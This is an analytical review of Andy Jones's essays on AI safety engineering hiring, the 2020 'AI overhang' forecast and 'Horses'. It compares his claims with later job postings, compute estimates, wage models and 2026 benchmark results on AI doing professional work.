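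In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the companies building the most advanced models treat safety research and production implementation as distinct jobs. Researchers explore new methods, and implementers put them into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Anthropic had no public product when Jones wrote, so his claim about prototypes and experiments can still be right, but it doesn't cover all the engineering that these companies now do for safety.

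### Objections in the comments

Several readers disliked the word "great" in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. One EA Forum commenter asked for a more precise description and pointed out that a great engineer may not be able to contribute quickly to a machine learning library. Jones replied that he had left the description broad on purpose. He and other engineers had tried hard to define great software engineering and kept "missing the forest for the trees". He meant the test to stand in for skills that are hard to put into words.

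This is a fair defence, but he didn't address a practical problem with the test. Another commenter noted that you need to know a library well before you can think of a useful change to it, and suggested that safety engineers publish a couple of difficult practice problems instead. Those would have measured the same skill without making people guess which changes would be useful.

A LessWrong commenter criticized the question about AI's future. He argued that it selects for people who sound thoughtful, which has little to do with the job. Other technology companies already turn away applicants who talk well but code badly, he said, so those applicants will be overrepresented among the people Anthropic interviews. Now that Jones had published the question, they could also rehearse their answers. Jones replied that the question was a test for engineers to apply to themselves, "and that's as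 far as it goes". He declined to discuss Anthropic's interviews further, saying the commenter had explained well why he shouldn't. His reply doesn't quite fit the essay, which says he gives the test to people he meets, but nothing in the thread shows that Anthropic used the question to choose between candidates.

Location was a problem for some readers. One in Ukraine asked about remote work, and an engineer raising a child could only work part-time from home. Anthropic replied on LessWrong that it required people to work in person but sponsored visas. On the EA Forum, Jones described a looser requirement of at least 25% of the time in San Francisco. He conceded that this lost the company some talent but said the cultural benefits seemed worth it so far. He also said most of the friction with remote colleagues came from time zones, which is a better argument for hiring people in nearby time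 zones than for making them come to an office. Anthropic still expects staff to spend at least 25% of their time in one of its offices.

Someone questioned whether there was a shortage of engineers, since most people at the effective altruism meetups they had been to in Boston and the Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones gave three reasons why Anthropic was still short of them: engineers didn't know about the need, they often lacked numerical and distributed systems experience, and Anthropic wanted "very, very good" ones.

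Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had just received about 500 applications for 30 places on its machine learning training programme. Redwood hadn't expected so many, which surprised a self-taught programmer on LessWrong. He wrote that people in AI safety had been calling the situation an emergency for years while making it seem that only a top programmer in the right place could help. The applications don't refute Jones, because most people who need the course can't yet pass his test. But they show that plenty of people wanted to help, and that much of the shortage came from a lack of training and of employers willing to provide it.

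The most important objection, which got the least attention, came from a LessWrong reader who asked why anyone should expect this work to reduce risk overall, given the argument that OpenAI had increased it. The discussion soon turned into a dispute about the word "plausible", and Jones took no part. 80,000 Hours did take the problem seriously in its review, warning that engineers could accidentally increase the danger by speeding up AI in general, though the experts it consulted thought most non-safety projects were unlikely to do harm.

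Jones's essay has no good answer to the objection that the skills he asks for are as useful for building a more powerful model as for studying its faults. He has done both kinds of work at Anthropic. Whether a new engineer reduces risk therefore depends a lot on which projects the employer assigns and what it does with the results.

### The missing guide

Jones had planned to publish a second post with the essay, on how to acquire the skills. It was much harder to write than he expected, so he sent readers to an 80,000 Hours guide instead. An engineer with more than five years' experience complained that the guide seemed to be meant for beginners.

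In the comments, Jones promised comprehensive advice "Soon(TM)" and gave a short version. He said someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before a lack of machine learning knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to getting hired. He thought the path was longer and harder to predict for people without the mathematics.

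The full guide seems never to have appeared. His EA Forum account had no such post in May 2024, and in July 2026 the essay still included the line "watch this space". Someone has updated the essay's list of places to apply, which now includes Apollo, founded in 2023, and no longer includes Cohere, whose safety work several commenters had asked about.

Other people took on the work of training engineers. In *Skilling-up in ML Engineering for Alignment*, McDougall (2022) linked to Jones's essay and surveyed readers about the best ways to learn these skills. McDougall later founded ARENA, which trains people in machine learning for AI safety work. ARENA had 29 in-person participants in January and February 2026. It ran again in May and June, with a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a final project. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research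 Engineering* is a guide for people studying alone, arranged in levels like a role-playing game. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave a job or family.

### Did the essay change who applied?

The essay's influence is clearest in career advice. The 80,000 Hours review of February 2022 thanks Jones first among its advisers and repeats his test almost word for word. It says people who could add a feature to a major library, or fix a bug in one, can probably apply directly to Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI or Redwood. 80,000 Hours' 2023 *AI safety technical research career review* also links to the essay, but judges that leading research probably has more impact than contributing to it as an engineer or in a similar role.

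Ought, an AI lab that made a research assistant called Elicit, replied in November 2022 that AI safety also needed product builders, including designers and product managers. It argued that researchers now had concrete ideas for safer AI and needed people to turn them into working systems. Some of these systems show users how the AI reached its answer, so interface design is part of the safety problem. Like Jones, Ought was describing its own work to people it might want to hire.

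Comments also provide a little evidence about individual readers. One commenter sent the essay to quite a few friends who were great programmers. Another asked Jones how far he was from the bar, talked it over with friends, and reported that one of them had decided to apply.

So people read the essay, and it shaped the advice that others gave. Its effect on hiring is harder to judge, because there seem to be no public application numbers or statements from new employees naming the essay as a reason they applied. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) had already reported that some safety teams were looking for a growing number of engineers, so the essay's message wasn't new. Jones added a concrete test that people could share with others.

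### Demand for engineers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a reader asked Jones on the EA Forum whether his observations still held, and got no answer. Job adverts provide a partial answer. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the organisation's job board averaged 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the AI safety and security roles on the same board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board tags each role with one or more main skills.

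| Employer | Postings | Software engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 21% | 43% |
| Six large AI developers | 645 | 39% | 37% |
| Anthropic alone | 253 | 42% | 39% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 33% | 54% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 12% | 40% |

Anthropic asked for software engineering about twice as often as employers in general, which fits the idea that Jones's essay described his own company better than the whole field. Almost half of all software engineering roles were also tagged as research. Information security, one of the specialities he called optional, was the most common skill at the large developers, appearing in 49% of their postings.

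These figures show what employers want, but not which jobs they struggle to fill. Surveys are more useful for that, and they mostly no longer name engineers. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. In January 2026, *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026) named research managers and executives instead.

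*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the available evidence from spring 2026, describes a field with many juniors and too few experienced people. According to the review, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while organisations lack senior researchers to supervise them. The review has no separate section on software engineers. This could mean that the shortage of engineers has eased, or that nobody has asked about it, because much of the evidence comes from a few organisations that train researchers.

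Experienced engineers still seem to be scarce. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers. They wanted engineers who could design complex systems, had already shipped good code in a demanding job, and could turn a vague request into working software. Candidates didn't need years of experience in AI safety, but they did need to care about it and be able to explain why. Many of these employers have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies.

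Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 by 30 June 2026, up from $315,000 to $340,000 in January. The company looks for significant engineering experience, but also for some experience of AI research and some familiarity with safety research. Jones asked for neither of these, so a strong engineer from outside the field may find this job harder to get than his essay implied. Anthropic says that candidates needn't have every skill.

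The closest match to Jones's original pitch now comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. In June 2026, its *Software Engineer* listing required applicants to write good production code efficiently, know Python, and have communication, teamwork and interpersonal skills. Experience with cloud computing, security and running machine learning systems was desirable. These requirements closely match Jones's "great software engineer" and "easy to get on with". The listing was open to engineers from junior to staff level, with salaries from £65,000 to £145,000.

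Pull requests, which Jones used as a test of skill, have also been proposed as a way to train people. MATS's interviewees said that applicants often struggle to navigate large production code bases, and some suggested giving fellows access to one to practise contributing changes. But AI agents now write entire features at some of these companies. The interviewees found that senior engineers spot and correct bad AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Writing a pull request is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2021, and being able to judge the quality of one matters more.

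## Two essays on the speed of AI progress: "Are we in an AI overhang?" and "Horses"

Jones posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong in July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3. In it, he predicted far larger models within months. Five years later, in *Horses*, he described how quickly an AI model had taken over part of his job.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is a period when someone could build a much stronger AI system but nobody has tried. When someone does, the system is far more capable than people expected. Jones worried that GPT-3 had exposed an overhang. He thought it would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with "timelines measured in months".

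His main reason was money. He took an estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's training compute and guessed another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Their combined spending was $120 billion a year, which he rounded to $100 billion, so a $1 billion language model would use about 1% of it. Waymo, a self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from market.

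The labour guess was probably too high. Jones's figures imply that staff made up two-thirds of the total cost, whereas *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts staff at 29% to 49% of the development costs of four large models, including GPT-3.

He then worked out what compute should cost. His unit was the PFLOPS-day, a million billion operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost $10,000 and ran at about 0.03 PFLOPS. Spread over a year, the cost per PFLOPS-day is

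$10,000 / (0.03 × 365) ≈ $900

which Jones rounded to $1,000. A $1,000 gaming card could reach 0.125 PFLOPS on the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need. The same sum gives about $22, which he rounded to $25.

At $1,000 per PFLOPS-day, $5 million buys 5,000 PFLOPS-days. A model 100 times larger than GPT-3 needs 500,000, which costs $500 million at that price or $12.5 million at $25 per PFLOPS-day. The big technology companies could afford either amount. Jones doubted that anyone could reach the $25 price in practice, but thought it a useful bound. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts the model's training compute at 3,640 PFLOPS-days rather than 5,000, so both totals should be about a quarter lower.

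### What could have stopped it

Jones also considered obstacles that money might not remove. Kaplan's 2020 paper on scaling laws predicted that the trend would break down at around 10,000 PFLOPS-days, less than three times what GPT-3 used. Jones suspected that longer passages of text would move this limit, or that he had misunderstood it. Later models went far past it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 240,000 PFLOPS-days.

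On data, he assumed that the amount of training text must grow with the square root of compute. GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens, so a model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion, and he reckoned the world's 130 million books alone contain more than that. But the need for text came sooner than he expected, because DeepMind found in 2022 that it could get better results from a smaller model trained on much more text. That model, Chinchilla, used 1.34 trillion tokens and less than twice GPT-3's compute, according to figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). If training text grows from Chinchilla's level with the square root of compute, a model needs 10 trillion tokens at only 100 times GPT-3's compute.

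Chips were a tighter limit. Jones estimated that GPT-3 used about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a project 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's supply, and he expected several companies to start one. He also worried about networking, since a model 1,000 times larger would mean linking 500,000 V100s instead of 500. This problem turned out to be solvable. The *Compute-intensive models* database lists a cluster of 100,000 much faster chips for Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025.

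GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and with the simplest design, the compute needed for longer inputs rises with the square of their length. Jones was less worried about running costs. He estimated that GPT-3 produced 500 pages per dollar, so a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer.

He admitted that three of these problems (chips, networking and text length) might take more than months to solve, which should have made him less confident in the forecast. The existing trend he cited should have too, because even if the compute in the largest training runs doubles every 3.5 months, a hundredfold increase takes almost two years.

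### His verdict nine months later

In the comments, one reader asked why Google and DeepMind hadn't already trained such models in private. Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, replied that they could afford to but didn't believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. He said they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

This explanation held up well. When another reader pointed out nine months later that no known project had come close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, Jones agreed. He called his post "shrill", wished he had made more concrete predictions, and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still believed in the overhang, since companies could have run AI projects on vastly larger budgets. But he said that convincing the people with the money had proved much harder than he had expected, and that he wasn't unhappy about this.

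Jones attributes the mistake to assuming that his reaction to GPT-3 was close to typical, when it was an outlier. GPT-3 had changed his mind enormously, and he had dropped everything to redirect his career towards AI safety. He knew of nobody else who had done so, even among people he would have expected to react the same way. His forecast depended on how executives would respond to GPT-3, and he had assumed they would respond as he did.

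By then he thought a hundredfold jump was very unlikely within 18 months, but he still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one. Google's PaLM came out about a year later and used 8 times as much compute as GPT-3, so this revised forecast was nearly right.

### When the larger models arrived

One hundred times GPT-3's compute is 3.14×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 fell slightly short of this in March 2023 and that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra exceeded it in December 2023, 40 months after the essay. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimates indicate that it was also the first to exceed 1,000 times GPT-3's compute.

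| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.14×10²³ | 1 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | 159 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10²⁶ | about 1,500 |

The GPT-4 and Gemini figures are rough, and a modest error could mean that GPT-4 was the first to reach the hundredfold mark. Still, a model almost certainly reached it in 2023, about three years after the essay. This is close to the overall trend found by Epoch AI, in which training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or a hundredfold in 34 months. Companies made the investment Jones expected, but gradually.

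His cost estimates were more accurate than his dates. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, took 115 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, each PFLOPS-day cost about $70, much closer to Jones's lower bound than to his $1,000 figure.

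This comparison depends on an outside estimate of compute, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says such estimates have typically been too high. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is about 318 times GPT-3's compute. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, and a reply there by Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models could still be above that threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to break OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold jumps in training compute.

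These disclosures weaken the overhang argument. Jones thought that money and existing methods were enough to build a vastly better system in 2020. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for how little compute the 2026 Claude models needed. Nobody had those algorithms in 2020, so a company that spent $500 million that year would have got a much worse model than one trained at a similar scale today. The overhang in ability was therefore probably smaller than the overhang in budgets.

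Jones had also guessed what would happen once a model reached 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3. If it was obviously better than people at a wide range of work, investment would climb towards a substantial share of world GDP. If not, he hoped progress would slow and leave the world with something "merely HyperGoogle". Grok-3 wasn't obviously better than people at most work, yet investment kept climbing.

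### Horses, chess and new hires

*Horses* began as a five-minute talk that closed a small workshop in the summer of 2025. Jones published it on 8 December that year. He argues that a technology can improve steadily for a long time without affecting those who do the same work, and then replace them quickly once it catches up.

His first example is the engine. Inventors built steam engines from about 1700, and by his account engines then got 20% better each decade for 200 years, which compounds to about 38 times better. For the first 120 years, horses "didn't notice at all". In 1920 the United States had 25 million of them, and not very long afterwards 93% were gone, leaving fewer than 2 million. (The dates don't quite fit together, because 120 years after 1700 is 1820, a full century before his count of 25 million horses.)

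Jones's next example is chess, where he says computers have gained 50 Elo a year since 1985. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but by 2010 could expect to lose 90%.

These numbers can't all be right. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 90% leads by 400 × log₁₀9, or about 382 points. Falling from 90% to 10% takes a swing of twice that, 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster would still score about 34%. The starting date also looks late, at least for the best machines, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

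The crossing in his example takes 15 of the 40 years, so it is hardly sudden. But his point holds in a weaker form, since anyone who judges progress by results against a fixed opponent will underestimate it for years and then feel that it has sped up. Suppose a computer starts 1,000 Elo points behind a grandmaster and gains 200 over four years. Its expected score rises from 0.3% to 1%, which the grandmaster would barely notice. If it starts 100 points behind instead, the same gain raises its expected score from 36% to 64%.

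Jones then describes his own job, a large part of which in 2024 was answering technical questions from new Anthropic employees. He and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 a month. In December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions he used to get had disappeared, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of what he cost. He hopes people will get the two decades horses had, but thinks "we're getting a lot less".

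### Spending and ability

Jones shows the performance of engines and chess computers improving steadily, but for AI he shows spending, which had reached 2% of US GDP a year and kept doubling. A company can double its spending without getting a model that is twice as good.

He was right that investment would continue. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the new AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

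Measures of ability have also risen, but less steadily than he implies. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argues in a thread of short posts that this was mostly due to OpenAI speeding up, and that Anthropic did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company roughly doubled its pace once and otherwise improved at a nearly constant rate.

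A newer acceleration is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at how well OpenAI's models, before undergoing reinforcement learning, predict code from the company's own codebase. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that the models' measured capabilities haven't sped up to match. None of this supports Jones's picture of steady progress, but a speed-up makes his worry about timing more serious.

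### One task in a larger job

Jones concedes that answering questions was only part of his job. Judging by his figures, Claude also did more than replace him, since making answers easier to get seems to have led people to ask many more questions. If 80% of the staff's 4,000 questions went to Claude, they account for 3,200 of the 30,000 it answered. The other 26,800 may have come from new employees, or from people who would never have bothered a busy colleague.

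That didn't help horses, because people wanted them mainly for pulling things, and engines met the extra demand for cheap pulling. Jones had other work to do, but *Horses* doesn't say how much of it Claude could also do. That share matters more than the number of questions.

AI can do a large share of an engineer's tasks without speeding up the whole project nearly as much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times faster, enough to fit an eight-hour job into five hours, but makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one kind of labour involved, researchers also need compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from more compute and data.

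### Why people aren't horses

Some readers found the comparison with horses grotesque. Others pointed out that it was really about jobs, and that losing a job isn't the same as dying. People can also own property, vote and change occupations, which horses couldn't do.

Changing occupations only helps while there is other work that machines can't do more cheaply. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this by dividing work into tasks of varying complexity, with machines taking over more complex ones as technology improves. Wages can rise forever if enough complex tasks always remain. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment in machines.

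A simplified version shows how wages can rise and then fall. Suppose that people spend equally on every kind of task, that machines can do a share a of the tasks as well as a worker can, and that there are k machines per worker. Compared with a world without machines, the wage is

w = (k(1 − a)/a)^a

until it falls back to 1, where it stays. With nine machines per worker, automating half the tasks triples wages. Automating 90% of them brings wages back to 1, even though output per worker rises from 6 to 10. With 90 machines per worker, wages would be about 8 instead. So a worker whose pay has gone up with each new tool can't safely assume that the next one will raise it again.

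In the same example, with 90% of tasks automated and nine machines per worker, wages make up only a tenth of output and the owners of the machines get the rest. People who own plenty of shares could do very well, but people who live on wages would need the government to redistribute income. Voters can make that happen, which is the best reason to think people will do better than horses. But if Jones is right about the speed of AI progress, governments have less time to act than the slow early years of automation might lead them to expect.

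### Evidence from 2026

The strongest evidence for "a lot less" than two decades comes from freelance work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real paid projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

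This is a gain of about 575 Elo points in roughly a year, compared with the 50 a year Jones gives for chess. At the same pace, AI would go from matching professionals on 10% of projects to matching them on 90% in under a year and a half. This is a crude extrapolation from two scores on one benchmark, and the hardest projects may take much longer. Even so, the benchmark is a far better example of sudden equivalence than chess.

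Results are less dramatic for work inside an organisation. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. A freelance project usually comes with clear instructions and ends with a file to hand over, while an employee often has to work out what is worth doing.

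Employers still pay a lot for people who can do that. Anthropic raised its advertised salaries for alignment engineers during 2026, even as its models took over more of the coding. This is consistent with Jones's argument, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for a long time before they fall.
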